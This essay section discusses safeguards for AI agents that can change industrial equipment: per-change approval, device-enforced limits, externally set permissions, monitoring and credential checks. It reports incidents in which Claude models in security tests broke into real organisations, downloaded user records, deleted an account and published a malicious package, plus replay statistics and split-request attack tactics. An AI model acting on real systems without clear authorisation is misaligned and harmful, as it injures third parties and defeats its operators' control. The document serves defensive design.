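Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. "Start pump 2" is only a suggestion when it comes from a chatbot, but an agent with live access to the controls can send the command. Such an agent therefore needs stricter rules than a chatbot, even when the same technician uses both.

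#### Approval before writing

The agent should be able to read what it needs for the diagnosis, but should stop for approval before each change. The approval request should name the machine, show the current and proposed values side by side, and explain the expected result and how to undo the change, so that the technician can judge it. Approval should cover only that change and expire if unused. A change to a protective function should require either approval from a second person or someone at the machine to turn the key that permits writing.

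Some of these limits can exist outside the model. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, which gives agents separate commands for reading a device and for changing it, and records which safety limits apply to each device. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of limiting a robot arm's speed and angles. If the device enforces such a limit, the limit holds even when the agent has misunderstood the situation.

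An assistant can mistake a physical fault for a software fault. In an early trial, researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise that foam in the samples, not a software bug, was causing errors. An agent could also try to correct a stuck float by editing the program, so the person who approves the change should look at the equipment as well as the screen.

#### When the agent is wrong about its permission

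Approval doesn't help if the agent thinks it already has permission. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that built the tests and employs most of Linder's co-authors. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

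In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and a closer analysis. The model Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to break into a fictional company but found a real one with almost the same name. In its written reasoning, the model described the website as real but treated it as part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.

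Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered information and measured how often the model went on to interact with the real company's system.

| Information added | Model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system saying access is not permitted | 23%, almost all of it reading only |
| Instruction from the operator saying access is prohibited | 0% |

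More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while clear statements about permission made a large one. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not cover one. Requiring the model to state where its permission came from before any write would therefore be a simple safeguard, but it should not be the only one, because a model's answer to a question may differ from what it does during a long task.

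Permission notices might not have stopped every model. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. In replays, it kept taking harmful steps when Anthropic gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic said the models believed they were in a simulation, but in September it withdrew that explanation as too strong and concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task.

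These percentages don't predict how a repair agent would behave. Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off its usual cyber safeguards, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models also took severely harmful actions only about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. But the same underlying mistake could easily occur at a plant, even if nobody lied to the agent. A technician might tell it that it is connected to a test bench, not knowing that a colleague has moved the cable to the live controller. Two stations might each have a "pump 2". In both cases the agent could reach the wrong machine with what looked like permission.

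Plants can reduce this risk by setting the agent's permissions outside the conversation. The person responsible for the equipment can list the machines and values that the agent may change, and the network can block changes to anything else. The agent should never treat access to a controller as permission to change it. It should stop and ask if it finds something that doesn't match the work order, such as an unexpected serial number.

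The agent also needs a way to give up. Anthropic replayed another incident with instructions that let the model end an impossible task without penalty. When replayed from the point where its original target had stopped working, the model ended the task every time within four turns. From a later point, where it was considering whether its surroundings were real, it ended the task only 40% of the time within ten turns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried repeatedly to abandon its task, but the command to do so didn't work, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

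Somebody should also monitor an agent while it works on live equipment. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido was concerned that Anthropic's tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Isolation alone would not have covered every case. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate British test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

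### If the information is public, why withhold it?

This objection is right for much repair knowledge. Linder and colleagues rate the expertise in an answer partly because simple help may add little to what an internet search provides. If the manual explains an alarm, refusing to explain it barely slows attackers and wastes the time of technicians, who are far more numerous.

The objection that the information is already public is weaker when the assistant applies it to a particular target. A tested program for a specific site is not public, even if the controller's manuals are. At Monterrey, Claude read a vendor's documentation and turned it into login attempts within hours, although anyone could have read the same pages. An assistant can therefore explain what a manual says and still decline to turn it into a finished tool for changing equipment the user may not own.

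A publicly known safety bypass is a separate case. Even if a video already shows how to defeat a guard, an assistant has reason to withhold the method because it could injure the worker who asked.

### Would credentials exclude small operators?

If an assistant demanded proof of authorization for ordinary questions, it would probably shut out some small operators. A small waterworks may have no work-order system, no security team and only one technician, who also has other duties. There seem to be no figures on how many such operators would fail a check.

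Requiring credentials only for a few dangerous functions would reduce the damage. A technician who wants to understand a fault, replace a sensor or write a maintenance record would not need any. For the dangerous functions, AI companies could accept several kinds of proof. An equipment supplier could vouch for a customer it already knows, or a regional association could register its members' technicians, as NASTF does for locksmiths. For a single machine, turning the key at the control panel could serve as proof. A utility whose technician lives two hours from the station would need to make another arrangement with its supplier before anything breaks.

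### What if harmless parts add up to harm?

An attacker can divide a task into questions that each look like maintenance. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can miss this. They cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which requests looked minor individually but together supplied decisive parts of an attack. A single message can also mix a harmful step with routine ones. In one of their examples, a user asks for two ordinary updates to a hospital's backup power system and a third change that could delay emergency power. An assistant that judged the message by its general subject might approve all three.

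Looking at the whole conversation helps with both problems. A repair normally moves towards a working machine with its protections on. Questions are more worrying if they move from one controller to many, from reading data to writing it, or from understanding an alarm to hiding it. The assistant could then ask what has changed, or stop adding detail, without treating the earlier questions as suspicious.

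Monitoring whole accounts can flag legitimate work, because repairs also involve many small questions and a contractor may visit several sites in one day. It also requires the AI company to store what technicians tell it about their plants. A careful attacker may evade it by spreading the questions over several accounts or asking an open-weight model the most revealing ones.

An assistant can't reliably piece together a plan that someone has deliberately split across separate questions. It can avoid giving the step that turns the earlier answers into a change on live equipment, and the plant can make that step difficult with access limits and independent safety devices. These measures work even if every earlier question seemed to be about a repair.
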